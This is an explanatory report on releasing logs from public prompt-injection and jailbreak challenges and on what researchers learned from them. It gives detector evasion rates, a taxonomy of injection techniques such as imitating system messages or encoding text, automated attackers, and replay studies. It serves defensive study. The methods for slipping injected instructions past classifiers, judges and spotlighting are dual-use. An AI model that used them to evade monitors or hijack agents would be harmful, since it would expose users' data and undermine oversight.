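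Dangerous subject matter is the strongest reason to withhold a log where it applies, because a correct answer about chemical weapons would still be useful to someone who found it after Claude was fixed. But it applies to few challenges, because most prompt-injection logs contain no harmful answers. Anthropic could not use this argument to withhold a log like the Arena's, and Gray Swan doesn't need it.

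### Exposing the model's maker

Companies also have reason to fear the release of a log. The Arena already publishes success rates for each named model, so some embarrassment is unavoidable. A log would add thousands of specific failures that a journalist, a competitor or an official could quote. Events in June 2026 made the possibility of an official doing so more concrete.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After the US government learned of their report, it placed export controls on Fable 5 and a related model on 12 June. These required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals inside and outside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real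 time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

The jailbreak came from the Amazon researchers' own report, not from a challenge log, so publishing or withholding logs would not have affected it. The case is relevant here because it showed companies how much a single reported jailbreak could harm them.

It may not even have been a serious one. Anthropic found that many weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion. But Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) also quotes Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had read the report at Anthropic's invitation, as saying the government's response "seems way out of line"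 with what the researchers had found.

If officials can react this strongly to one modest finding, a company's lawyers will be reluctant to see several hundred successful attacks on its newest model published under its name. They might advise it to stop sponsoring public challenges, or to make secrecy a condition of sponsorship. That would be a loss, because organisers depend on companies for prize money and access to models.

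Yet Anthropic could show that the finding was unremarkable, its best defence, only because it had the details of the attack and could try it on other developers' models. Although secrecy protects companies from some unfair criticism, a company whose model performs badly in a published summary needs the same details to argue that the failures were trivial or that its competitors share them.

Anthropic responded to the affair by drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft has four criteria: how much capability the jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily someone could obtain it. A technique that is already available online scores high on the last criterion, so publishing a log would raise the severity scores of the attacks in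 it. This gives companies that adopt the scale one more reason to object to publication. Attacks that only make a model do something harmless should still score low overall, because they add little capability.

### The demand for open data

The best-known critic of this secrecy is Pliny, who took part in Anthropic's public test in February 2025 and later described the test in an interview with Latent Space, *Jailbreaking AGI* (2025).

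Pliny had passed about four of the eight levels when the interface stopped showing new questions, and got through the rest by resubmitting an old answer. VentureBeat's *Anthropic claims new AI security method blocks 95% of jailbreaks* also reported the bug, which let other participants advance in the same way. Anthropic fixed the bug, announced that nobody had won yet, and invited people to keep trying. Pliny, who was back at the start, asked what participants would get out of it and whether Anthropic would release the data they were giving it for free.

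Pliny expected Anthropic to offer money and refused in advance to continue unless the company released the data. On 5 February Anthropic announced prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 but didn't release the data, and Pliny stayed out.

The complaint about unpaid work has some force. Anthropic eventually paid $55,000, or about $15 for each of the 3,700 hours, but all of it went to four entrants, and the other participants were not paid. They did know when they started that nobody had promised them anything. Pliny argues that they should get something other than money, saying that people "deserve to view the fruits of their collective labors".

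Pliny also argues that open data would make everyone's work more efficient, since no company has enough researchers to explore a model's weaknesses alone. John V, who works with Pliny in a hacker group called BT6, said in the same interview that companies ask the group to test their systems under contracts that forbid publication. Some of them lose interest when the group asks for open data. John V described BT6's policy as being open source "up until we can't be", and the group doesn't always refuse such work when the data must stay closed.

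Organisers have responded to demands for the logs mainly through their terms and their release decisions. Anthropic does not address them in its account of the test. Gray Swan has explained which attacks it considered safe to publish and why the rest should stay private. Sponsors' terms probably matter too, but companies rarely make those contracts public. John V's account is the best evidence that they exist, and it comes from one side of the negotiations.

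The two sides disagree less about timing than it seems. Pliny accepts that organisers could release data after a delay, and doesn't mind if they keep it from a hostile country. Nearly two years have passed since Anthropic's test, and the company was testing an updated version of the classifiers by May 2025, so concern about live vulnerabilities is now a weak reason to keep that log closed. The dangerous answers are still a good reason to withhold part of the log, but not the failed attempts. Anthropic would have to separate those attempts from the dangerous answers, and it knows that its judge made mistakes.

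An open log would also help settle a factual disagreement about the judge's accuracy. Pliny complained that the judge wrongly passed many answers and wrongly failed others. Anthropic's 0.26% figure covers only outcomes that would have changed if the company had run the judge again. It doesn't measure how often the judge gave a confident verdict that was wrong, which only someone with the conversations can check.

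The disagreement about safety is more fundamental. Pliny regards most safeguards inside models as a waste of time, because a skilled attacker who meets a refusal will just switch to another model. If that is right, publishing ways round the safeguards does the public very little harm. This is a fair point about many jailbreaks, where the attacker is the user and can pick any model. It is weaker when only the best models can give the dangerous help, because the attacker then has no better alternative. It doesn't apply to indirect prompt injection, where the victim has chosen the model and an attacker who wants to reach the victim's email has to get past that model's safeguards.

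Pliny got a better deal from HackAPrompt. Pliny's only condition for lending the name to a track in 2025 was that the organisers release the track's data, and they did. Volunteers with a strong enough reputation can evidently negotiate for open data before a contest begins, at least when the subject is not weapons. Most participants have no such leverage and can only decide whether to enter on the terms offered.

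## What have researchers learned from published logs?

Researchers have used published logs to measure how much work it takes to beat a defence, compare defences, classify the attacks people write, and train systems that detect or resist attacks. The measurements have been the most convincing results. Training has gone less well, partly because even a very large log can repeat the same few ideas many times.

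### How hard a defence is to beat

Failed attempts are what make a log useful for measuring effort, and *LLMail-Inject*, the competition with a simulated email assistant, recorded hundreds of thousands of them. Its organisers tested four defences, separately and all at once:

- a text classifier, Microsoft's Prompt Shield, which judges whether an email reads like an injection;
- TaskTracker, which compares a language model's internal activity before and after it reads the emails, and raises the alarm if the model's task seems to have changed;
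- a judge, which is a language model with instructions to flag injections;
- spotlighting, which detects nothing, but marks the emails with unusual characters and tells the assistant not to obey anything inside the marks.

Participants knew how each defence worked and faced no penalty for failing, so the results come from attackers who were adapting to each defence.

The success rate per attempt is a poor measure of how hard a level was. Teams often spent a long time developing an attack on one level and then used it on others, so the level where they developed it had all the failures and the rest looked easy. The organisers instead used a team success rate, which is the number of teams that beat a level divided by the number that tried it. This counts each team once per level, regardless of how many attempts it made.

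On the levels where participants had to extract a profit forecast from GPT-4o mini, 60% of teams beat the text classifier, 53% beat spotlighting, 44% beat TaskTracker and 32% beat the judge. When all the defences were combined, 17% of teams beat them. These rates depend on which teams tried each level, and strong teams may have chosen the harder ones, but the organisers found a similar ranking when they counted only teams that had solved several levels.

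The same share of teams may beat two defences even though one takes far more work to beat. The organisers therefore also counted how many attempts each successful team made on a level before its first success. The average was 89 for the text classifier, 159 for TaskTracker and 506 for the judge. These figures can't be calculated from a list of successful attacks alone because they include failed attempts.

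The number of attempts varied widely between teams, with standard deviations of 426, 519 and 948, all much larger than the averages. Since a team can't make fewer than zero attempts, most successful teams must have needed far fewer attempts than average, while a few needed far more. For example, if nine teams needed ten attempts each and a tenth team needed 800, the average would also be 89. The median would describe the typical team better, and anyone can calculate it from the released team codes and times.

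The averages also leave out every team that gave up. This probably understates the judge's strength most, because the judge stopped the largest share of teams. Teams needed the most attempts on the simplest level, which had only two emails in the inbox, but that may be because many of them started there and were still learning.

The stage-by-stage record also revealed a trade-off for attackers. In the first phase, about 180,000 emails reached the assistant without setting off a detector, and 4% of them made it call its email tool. The detectors caught another 183,000, and 19% of those made the assistant call the tool. Text forceful enough to control the model was apparently also easier to detect. Softening an attack to get it past the detector often stopped it from working on the assistant.

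### Comparing defences on the same attacks

During the competition, each defence faced only the attacks that teams aimed at it. Afterwards, the organisers used the log to compare defences more evenly. They ran all the detectors on every email that had made the assistant call its tool, 25,323 from the first phase and 3,688 from the second. The table gives each detector's recall, the share of these attacks that it caught.

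| Detector | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier, original version | 60.4% | 42.5% |
| Text classifier, updated version | 67.8% | 48.7% |
| TaskTracker using Phi-3 | 76.1% | 89.6% |
| TaskTracker using Phi-3.5 | 94.9% | 99.1% |
| TaskTracker using Phi-4 | 88.1% | 99.8% |
| Language-model judge | 99.4% | 96.5% |

The text classifiers missed participants' attacks more often in the second phase than in the first, while TaskTracker missed them less often, so whether the attacks became harder to detect depends on the detector. The judge still caught nearly all of them, but its miss rate rose from 0.6% to 3.5%.

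The organisers also tested combinations of detectors, counting an attack as caught if any detector flagged it. The original text classifier and the Phi-3 version of TaskTracker together caught 89.0% of the first-phase attacks. This is close to the 90.5% expected if their misses were unrelated (1 − (0.396 × 0.239)), so the two detectors mostly miss different attacks. The Phi-3 and Phi-4 versions of TaskTracker together caught 92.7%, compared with an expected 97.2%. Combining different kinds of detector therefore brings more of the expected benefit than combining two of the same kind.

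All four detectors together caught 99.8%, only slightly more than the judge alone, and raised more false alarms. The organisers ran the detectors at the competition's settings on 1,000 real emails from Enron, the collapsed American energy company. The judge flagged 5% of them and the full combination flagged 10%.

These recall figures look much more reassuring than the team success rates. The judge caught 99.4% of the first-phase attacks, yet about a third of the teams that tried to steal the profit forecast got past it because they kept trying. An attacker whose attempts each had a 0.6% chance of escaping the judge would expect one to escape in about 167 tries, though that attempt would still have to work on the assistant. The replayed emails also include many that teams had written to beat some other defence. Recall on an old log is therefore a fair estimate of how well a detector handles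 copied attacks, but it overestimates how well the detector handles someone trying to beat it.

For the same reason, adding detectors to the judge raised recall by only 0.4 points but cut the share of teams that got through from 32% to 17%. In the second phase, nobody beat GPT-4o mini when all the defences were in place. The organisers had changed the classifier, the TaskTracker models, the judge's instructions and several other things between phases, so they couldn't say which change was responsible.

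### Mapping the kinds of attack

Published logs also let researchers compare the attacks people write with those in standard tests. In October 2026, Damianakis and Psounis merged twenty public datasets containing 868,374 records. Removing exact copies (48.8% of the records) left 444,498 distinct instructions, a collection they call PICorpus. About 94% of these came from public games (Lakera's password games, *LLMail-Inject* and the SaTML competition), and about 26,000 came from other sources.

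The researchers built a classification called PIAtlas to sort the attacks. It covers only how the attacker has written the text, not what the attacker wants or how the text reaches the model. For example, an attacker might want an assistant to send meeting notes to an outside address. PIAtlas has six categories for what the attacker could change in the rest of the message to make the model comply with that request. An attack can fall into several categories at once.

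Claude Opus 5.5 labelled 4,663 attack templates from thirteen benchmarks and 4,000 from *LLMail-Inject*'s first phase. One of the researchers labelled 300 templates without seeing the model's answers, and the two sets of labels agreed closely.

| What the attacker changes | Benchmarks | *LLMail-Inject* |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction itself, for example by cancelling earlier ones | 99% | 99% |
| Its apparent source, for example by imitating a system message | 35% | 76% |
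| How readable it is, for example by encoding or rewording it | 5% | 69% |
| The reason to comply, for example by claiming authority | 29% | 67% |
| The situation, for example by inventing a fictional world | 14% | 4% |
| The form of the answer, for example by forbidding a refusal | 8% | 12% |

Damianakis and Psounis conclude that people attacking a live defence favour methods that benchmarks under-sample. This is clearly true of hard-to-read text. Correcting the labels with the human sample lowers the *LLMail-Inject* figure for such text from 69% to about 63%, but no single benchmark exceeds 30%.

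The other gaps vary by benchmark. One benchmark dominates the average because it supplies 2,000 of the 4,663 templates, made by combining five standard wordings with 400 tool names. In AgentDojo, a widely used test of AI agents, 94% of the templates imitate a trusted source and 89% give a reason to comply, both higher shares than in *LLMail-Inject*. A company that tests its agent on AgentDojo therefore covers those two methods, though with only 36 templates.

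The *LLMail-Inject* column is also skewed. It over-represents attacks that at least partly worked, because the researchers drew it at random from a pool that includes every email marked as having made the assistant call its tool, but only about half of the labelled first-phase emails overall. Participants also knew that a detector was reading their emails, which gave them a strong reason to disguise the text. The same researchers found disguised text in only one of thirteen publicly disclosed attacks on real products, or two counting a documented variant. That list is short and leans towards systems with access to tools, but it suggests that many real attackers have not needed disguise. Disguise matters most to a company that relies on a detector, and that company will learn little about it from standard benchmarks.

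### Training detectors

A log with hundreds of thousands of labelled attacks can be used to train detectors, but early results were encouraging mostly because the tests were easy. *Detecting Prompt Injection Attacks Against Application Using Classifiers* describes training small classifiers on HackAPrompt's practice log. The researchers replaced the competition's target phrase with random strings so that a classifier could not just look for it. But they took their harmless examples from passages based on Wikipedia and tested on a random fifth of the combined data. A classifier could do well by distinguishing encyclopedia prose from chatbot prompts, and the test set would also contain close variants of attacks in the training data.

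In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much this kind of test exaggerates detectors' performance. Fomin trained detectors on 18 datasets of attacks and harmless text, including *LLMail-Inject*. Like TaskTracker, the detectors read a language model's internal activity. Fomin scored them by AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random attack as more suspicious than a random harmless text, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With Llama 3.1 8B, the score was 0.996 when the test examples came from the same datasets as the training examples. It fell to 0.912 when Fomin left each dataset out of training in turn and tested on it.

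This is because the datasets are easy to tell apart. A separate classifier correctly identified an example's dataset 96.6% of the time. Several datasets contain only attacks or only harmless text, so a detector can label their examples correctly just by recognising the dataset. When *LLMail-Inject* was left out of training, accuracy on its emails was 71% or 29%, depending on which point near the end of the input the detector read.

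A stricter way to test a classifier is to train it on earlier attacks and test it on later ones, as a company would have to do. Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, did this with the two phases of *LLMail-Inject*. They trained simple text classifiers to predict how far an email would get, and scored them by F1, which combines recall with the share of positive predictions that were right. When they trained on the first phase and tested on the second, instead of splitting the data at random, F1 fell from 0.82 to 0.46 for predicting whether an email would get past the defences, and from 0.53 to 0.08 for predicting whether the assistant would call its tool.

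The competition's design probably caused part of this collapse. The second phase had stronger defences and a blocklist, so an email in a style that used to get through was now more likely to fail, and the correct prediction for such emails had partly reversed. When the test was limited to emails that had reached the assistant, the classifier's AUC was 0.455, slightly worse than guessing. A company that updates its defences would face the same problem.

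Hashmi and colleagues argue that later stages are easier to predict. For cases where the assistant had called its tool, they predicted whether the email went to the attacker's chosen address with an F1 score of 0.94 in the second phase, but the AUC was only 0.625. About 84% of tool calls in the first phase had the right address, so a program that always answered yes would have had an F1 score of about 0.91 on that phase. The later stages may be more predictable mainly because the outcome varies less.

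Challenge logs contain very few ordinary messages, so a detector trained on them can raise false alarms. When researchers trained one on *LLMail-Inject* and BIPIA, a benchmark of attacks hidden in documents, it flagged 65% of a set of harmless prompts that contained suspicious words. Adding similar prompts to the training data cut the rate to 0.6%. Challenge organisers could help by publishing realistic harmless messages along with the attacks.

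The layout of the training examples seems to matter too. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen detectors at thresholds where each falsely flagged 1% of harmless text. One caught 95% of the attacks in BIPIA but 2% of those in AgentDojo. Its training data included complete BIPIA examples, along with 53 of the 62 attacks in another benchmark, InjecAgent, but only as short, isolated prompts. When Liu placed all 62 inside the kind of records an agent reads, the detector caught 52% of the ones in its training data and 56% of the others, so training on the isolated prompts gave it no advantage.

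The detector that did best on the two agent tests was trained on inputs formatted like an agent's, and its training data did not overlap with any of the benchmarks. Liu could inspect the training data of only two detectors and did not study challenge logs directly. But if the finding applies to challenge logs, a log that includes the model's full input will be much better for training than a list of attack texts. The *LLMail-Inject* organisers released the surrounding emails and the assistant's instructions, so researchers can rebuild the full input.

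Training a small detector may not always be worthwhile. Hashmi and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 mini, with no special training, on the *LLMail-Inject* emails. It scored an F1 of 0.92, against 0.67 for their own trained system, which costs less to run. In this case, the log was more useful for showing that a general model could detect the attacks than for training a specialised one.

### Does a bigger log teach more?

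The size of a log is therefore a poor guide to its value. The simplest problem is exact copies. Damianakis and Psounis removed them from the SaTML records in PICorpus, which reduced the total from 131,637 to 47,682. Successful attacks are also rare, making up 1.4% of the distinct *LLMail-Inject* entries and 4.9% of the SaTML ones. Failed attacks are essential for measuring effort, but training a model on attacks it already resists is less useful.

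Successes against strong defences also come from a few people. On a leaderboard from *LLMail-Inject*'s second phase, 23 teams had beaten Phi-3 behind the text classifier, but only three had beaten GPT-4o mini behind the judge. Attempts can be just as concentrated, as they were among workers in Anthropic's 2022 log. Doubling the number of participants might therefore add many more beginners' mistakes and only one or two new ways past a good defence.

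An experiment with automated attacks suggests that training on a larger number of successful attacks doesn't always help either. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) attacked the small open model Qwen3-4B with two programs that learn to write prompt injections by trial and error. One produced 4,282 successful attacks and the other 7,132. The researchers trained a copy of the model on each set, rewarding it for finishing the user's task without obeying the injected instruction. They then tested both copies on 40 tasks from a different benchmark, using three attack methods that were not in the training data, and reported the result for whichever method did best.

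Attackers hijacked the copy trained on the smaller set in 11 of the 40 tasks, and the copy trained on the larger set in 19. He and colleagues think that the second program kept reusing a few strategies in new wording. To test this, they had a language model extract the strategies in each set and grade, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well those strategies explained unfamiliar attacks. If a program kept finding new strategies, the score should have kept rising as its set grew. The score levelled off at about 0.2 for the first program, and stalled or fell after the early rounds for the second. A third program, rewarded for finding strategies not already in its collection, reached about 0.6.

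This is weaker evidence against large datasets than it first appears. The two sets came from different programs, so they differed in more than size. In three other comparisons, which used a different training method, a different model or both, the results differed by only one or two tasks out of 40, and the larger set did slightly better in one. The training method mattered more than the choice of set. When the researchers trained the model to copy the actions it would have taken without an attack, the version trained on the same 7,132 attacks lost only 5 of the 40 tasks, although it also completed fewer ordinary tasks.

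Still, the underlying problem is likely to affect human logs, because people also reuse what works. A team that finds a successful wording will try it on every level, and others will copy any attack they can see. But human logs should be more varied, because hundreds of people who start independently are less likely to settle on one trick than a single program rewarded each time the trick works.

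The *LLMail-Inject* organisers found some evidence of variety when they sorted the distinct prompts into 500 groups. Even the largest group contained only about 3,000 prompts, or 1.4% of the total. But they grouped the prompts by wording, and the main lesson of *PIPETTE* is that differently worded prompts can use the same strategy. The PIAtlas labels suggest less variety in methods, since four of the six each appear in about two thirds or more of the labelled emails. The study by He and colleagues used no human attacks, so the question remains open. Someone could settle it by training the same model on human logs of different sizes, and on smaller samples chosen to cover more strategies.

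### What people add to automated attackers

Human logs are already becoming less useful to large AI companies as bulk training data. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes an automated attacker that OpenAI built because models quickly overfit to existing datasets of attacks, including those from human red-teamers. A model could overfit to *LLMail-Inject*, for example, because nearly all of its prompts are attempts to make an assistant send one email.

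OpenAI trained GPT-Red against several defending models at the same time. In each round, GPT-Red received a goal, such as stealing private data, and one place to hide an instruction, such as a search result. It could try drafts on the defending model and revise them before submitting a final one. GPT-Red earned a reward if the attack worked, and the defender earned one for resisting the attack and completing the user's task. As the defenders improved, old attacks stopped working and GPT-Red had to find new ones. OpenAI then used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6.

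Wallace and colleagues compared GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 with people on scenarios from Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. GPT-5.5 roughly matched the human participants, although it had no special training as an attacker and used only one attack per scenario. GPT-Red succeeded in far more scenarios than either, although OpenAI had not trained it on those environments. These results are evidence against the idea that companies need a steady supply of human attacks to find ordinary prompt injections.

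Yet OpenAI could make that comparison only because people had attacked the same scenarios first. Automated attackers need outside tests as much as models do, because a company that uses the same attacker for training and testing may miss whatever that attacker never tries. The repetition in *PIPETTE* came from two other programs, so it doesn't show that GPT-Red has the same weakness, but the method used there would work well with a human log. A researcher could extract the strategies an automated attacker uses, check how many human attacks they explain, and study the ones left over, so a few hundred unusual human attacks would be more useful than another hundred thousand familiar ones.

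Human attacks can also serve as a starting point for an automated attacker. Damianakis and Psounis report preliminary tests in which a language model used PIAtlas as a guide for attacking recent models. Its success rate per attempt was within the range OpenAI reported for GPT-Red, without their needing to train an attacker on anything like OpenAI's scale. However, their attacker had access to the user's task in advance, and they have not yet published the full results.

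Human logs also still matter because researchers can use them without paying to build an automated attacker. OpenAI used about as much computing power on GPT-Red as on some of its largest reinforcement-learning runs. A university group can't afford that, but it can download *LLMail-Inject* for free and compare several detectors on it. The comparison between GPT-Red and people also covered only prompt injection, so it provides no evidence that automated attackers can replace people in finding jailbreaks for dangerous topics, where organisers have published the least.

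## Can results from a log be reproduced, and how long do the attacks stay useful?

Reproducing a log's results can mean recomputing the organiser's figures from the data, replaying an attack and seeing it beat the same system again, or using old attacks to learn about a newer system. A log can be excellent for recomputing figures but nearly useless for replaying attacks.

### Recomputing the organiser's figures

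Readers can recompute a success rate from the log alone, even after a company has retired the model. The usual obstacle is a component that the organiser can't publish. In *LLMail-Inject*, that component was Microsoft's production text classifier. The organisers published its output on every submission and released their other defences in full. Readers can therefore recompute how many teams beat the classifier, what share of attacks it caught, and how well it worked in combination with other detectors, but they can't run the classifier on a new email or rebuild the complete set of defences.

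Other organisers could copy this compromise. A company that refuses to release a filter has less reason to withhold the filter's verdicts on old attacks, although somebody might be able to train a rough imitation of the filter from several hundred thousand verdicts.

Recomputing a figure from a log checks the arithmetic but not the labels. In the SaTML contest, a chat counts as a success if the team submitted a correct guess and named that chat as the source. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* describes two ways this rule can mislabel chats. A team might extract the secret one character at a time over several chats, in which case only the last one counts, or extract it in one chat and then submit the guess from a new, empty one. The organisers found both cases to be rare in a sample, but anyone who recounts the successes will get the same total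 of 5,461, with the same errors. Correcting the labels requires reading the conversations, which the organisers published.

Published data can also help readers resolve errors in a paper. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports how people rated 6,642 model replies that an automated judge had classified as harmful. It lists 1,437 replies as harmful (78%) and 5,205 as harmless (22%), so the percentages are swapped relative to the counts. The paper also says that replies became rarer as the harm score rose, so the counts are probably right, and people agreed with the judge on only 22% of these replies. Readers can check this because the researchers released their data.

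### Replaying an attack on the same system

Replay is harder because a language model chooses its words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At 0, the model always chooses the most likely next word, and at higher values it chooses less likely words more often.

The *LLMail-Inject* organisers could not set the temperature to 0 because the models, especially Phi-3, then produced broken answers such as endless repetition. They kept the randomness and fixed the seed, the number from which a computer generates its random choices. Phi-3 still gave different answers to the same email, and sometimes an otherwise successful attack failed because the model put the tool call in the wrong format. Teams noticed, so the organisers let them resend the same email without a penalty.

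The raw log keeps every submission, including repeats, so a researcher can look up how often an identical email worked on the same level without running new tests. Gray Swan removed duplicate attacks on the same model and scenario before calculating its success rates. This keeps repeated attacks from distorting the rates, but it also hides how consistently each attack worked.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured the effect of randomness by sending 876 harmful requests to four small downloadable models. Each model answered every request 20 times, using four temperatures and five seeds, and a judge classified each answer as a refusal, partial help or full help. Depending on the model, the classification changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the requests.

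Even at temperature 0, the result changed for 5% to 12% of the requests. Larsen attributes this partly to tiny differences in how graphics chips carry out the same calculation, and partly to the judge's inconsistency, which alone explained at least 9 of the 81 changes for one model. These were plain requests without any jailbreak, so the percentages don't apply to a challenge log. But the models were least consistent on the requests they complied with more often, and results for an attack that sometimes works probably vary in a similar way.

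A replay can also give a different result because the log leaves out a setting. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 without any jailbreak. When the model answered each request once, a language-model judge found no successes. When it answered each request 100 times at a temperature of 0.8, the default in a popular program for running models at home, the judge found at least one success for half of the requests. One of the researchers informally reviewed the answers and put the figure at about 42%. A single failure in a log is therefore weak evidence that an attack doesn't work.

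Test settings can even reverse which of two attacks is more successful. On the model Vicuna, a method that keeps rewording the request succeeded on 64% of requests, and a method based on nested fictional scenes succeeded on 32%. When Nguyen and colleagues limited both methods to five answers per request, the rates became 16% and 66%. The change also left the rewording method with one starting point instead of five, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal. A reader who saw only the success rates could not have known that either condition mattered.

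Outsiders can't see every condition that affects an attack on a commercial model. Bazinska and colleagues point out that a request may also pass through filters the model's maker has added. Gray Swan's 2026 competition ran without such filters, so one of its attacks, if replayed through the ordinary service, may meet a filter that the participant never faced. Reasoning settings can also affect the results. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed the same attacks on Kimi K2, 30% succeeded with step-by-step reasoning on and 35% with it off.

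The model may also have changed or disappeared. *A Coin Flip for Safety* leaves out commercial models partly because companies often update or withdraw them without notice. These companies also frequently suspended the researchers' accounts for sending harmful requests. Downloadable models avoid both problems, since anyone can keep a copy.

Organisers can't stop a company from retiring a model, but they can record the details needed to replay an attack. These include the model version, defence settings, temperature, seed, the application's instructions, the number of tries, and the judge's version and instructions.

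### Why many successes fail the second time

Gray Swan's own reruns show that an attack logged as successful may not work again. Dziemian and colleagues reran each of the 2,679 successful attacks in their benchmark, including on the model where it first succeeded, and many failed on that model. The Claude and GPT models were among those where at least half of the attacks worked again, which the researchers present as a relatively good result.

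Logged attacks can fail on a rerun even if the models haven't changed. Suppose participants make 1,000 attempts, of which 900 have a 1% chance of working and 100 have a 50% chance. On average, 9 of the weak attacks and 50 of the strong ones succeed, so the log contains 59 successes. If the organiser reruns those 59 under identical conditions, about 25 of the 50 strong attacks will work and probably none of the 9 weak ones, so about 43% of the logged successes will work again.

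In general, if *p* is an attempt's chance of working and E means the average over all attempts, the expected success rate on a rerun is

E[*p*²] / E[*p*].

An attempt with success probability *p* has probability *p*² of succeeding both the first time, which puts it on the list, and again on the rerun. Dividing the average of *p*², E[*p*²], by E[*p*] gives the expected rerun success rate among listed attempts. In the example, this is 0.02509 / 0.059, or about 0.43.

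The formula also makes Gray Swan's result look better. If all attempts were equally likely to work, E[*p*²] / E[*p*] would equal the original success rate. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0.5% of attempts, so if those successes had been pure luck, about 0.5% of the successful attacks would have worked again. At least 50% did, although that figure rests on only 44 attacks. Many of the successes must therefore have come from attacks that work fairly reliably. The reruns support the conclusion that the models have real weaknesses, even though they cast doubt on individual rows.

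Totals are easier to reproduce than individual successes. If the organiser in the example reran all 1,000 attempts, around 59 would again succeed, but many of them would be different attacks. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026) describes a small test of this kind, in which researchers ran 60 attacks on an AI agent three times. The overall success rate stayed fairly stable, but when they sorted the attacks into 30 categories, only 16 categories had the same number of successes in all three runs.

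The remedy is to repeat each attack. In the example, the organiser could run the 59 successful attacks ten more times each, for a total of 590 runs, and keep those that work at least twice. This would keep about 99% of the strong attacks and 0.4% of the weak ones, so the final list would contain about 49 strong attacks and almost certainly no weak ones.

But the other 50 strong attacks failed on their only try, so they are among the 941 failures. A release that includes only successful attacks would leave out half of the strong ones. Finding them all would mean rerunning the failures too, though rerunning a random sample of the failures would be enough to estimate how many are strong.

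Dziemian and colleagues ran each attack once per model and recommend repeating runs to get more stable results. Bazinska and colleagues run each attack in their smaller b3 benchmark several times on every model.

Larsen recommends one to ten repeats, depending on the temperature, to establish what a model usually does. Someone worried about persistent attackers needs many more, because an attack that rarely works can still succeed over hundreds of tries.

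### Mistakes that survive a rerun

Repeating an attack helps show whether it succeeded by luck, but it doesn't correct a judge that makes the same mistake every time. Nguyen and colleagues tested a method that translates harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. It appeared to succeed in 96.0% of cases when any answer without a standard refusal phrase counted as a success. When a language model judged whether the answers were specific and convincing, the rate fell to 2.7%. The researchers read 50 of Vicuna's answers and found that 31 just translated the request back into English. Someone who replayed these attacks and checked only for refusal phrases would reproduce the 96% without finding out whether the attack works.

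Language models can be poor judges of whether a reply is harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* compared four of them with human ratings and found that, on average, they did only slightly better than chance. The test was unusually hard because it used only replies that another automated judge had already rated harmful. The models would probably do better on a typical set of replies, but a challenge's list of successes also contains only replies that passed its judge.

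*LLMail-Inject* largely avoids this problem because it used a simple program to judge whether attacks succeeded. Deciding whether a jailbreak succeeded takes much more judgement. A published response to a jailbreak is often more useful than a rerun, because readers can apply a better judge to the original response even if the model no longer exists.

### Old attacks on newer models

The *LLMail-Inject* organisers also replayed attacks from their log on models that were not in the challenge. The table compares the results with the same models' scores on earlier benchmarks, which mostly use a few fixed templates.

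| Model | Success rate of replayed attacks | Success rate on earlier benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 0–22% |
| GPT-5 mini | 47% | – |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 32% | Under 5% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 22.8% | At most 0.2% |

The SecAlign result is the most striking, because Meta had trained that model specifically to resist prompt injection. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini also had some extra protection, because the organisers passed them the emails as tool output, which OpenAI's models are trained to give lower priority than user instructions.

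These rates are not comparable with the contest's success rate of less than 1%, because the replay counted any unauthorised tool call as a success, while participants also had to get the address and text right and evade any detector. The two columns of the table also come from different attacks and tasks, but the gap between them is large enough to show that human attacks can reveal weaknesses that template-based tests miss, even in models the attackers never saw.

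Some of the attacks also worked on other tasks. The organisers gave GPT-4o the role of a coding agent and asked it to analyse a file containing the emails. In this setting 37% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 58% in the original one. The agent still had an email tool, so the attacker's goal stayed the same. In another test, a language model reworded successful attacks to pursue new goals. On GPT-4o, 28% of the reworded attacks made the model upload a file and 45% made it delete a calendar entry. An organisation testing a different kind of agent could therefore start from this log, but it would need to adapt the attacks first.

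Gray Swan's results suggest that attacks can become much less effective within one generation of models. Of the attacks in the 2026 benchmark, 45% succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% against the newer Gemini 3 Pro, which was not in the competition.

How long a set of attacks stays useful probably depends on which models they beat. The benchmark contains 344 attacks that beat Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 44 that beat Claude Opus 4.5, because attacks succeeded less often against the stronger model. Those 44 succeeded at rates between 44% and 81% on every other model, so attacks that beat the strongest models are likely to stay useful the longest. The 95 attacks that Gray Swan published had all failed on every closed model, so they will probably go out of date first.

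The *LLMail-Inject* organisers tried new attacks on the newest models they tested, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.2, rather than replaying old ones. They had GPT-5.4 extract 12 families of techniques from successful second-phase attacks and write 500 new prompts based on them. Of these, 90 worked on GPT-5.4 mini and 10 on GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.4 didn't refine the ones that failed. Techniques may therefore outlast the exact wording of attacks. But the organisers didn't test how well GPT-5.4 would have done without the log, and it already had a lot of information about prompt injection.

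Nobody appears to have published results from replaying the *LLMail-Inject* attacks against the leading models of late 2026. Such a test would take few resources and would show whether any attacks in a log from early 2025 still work.

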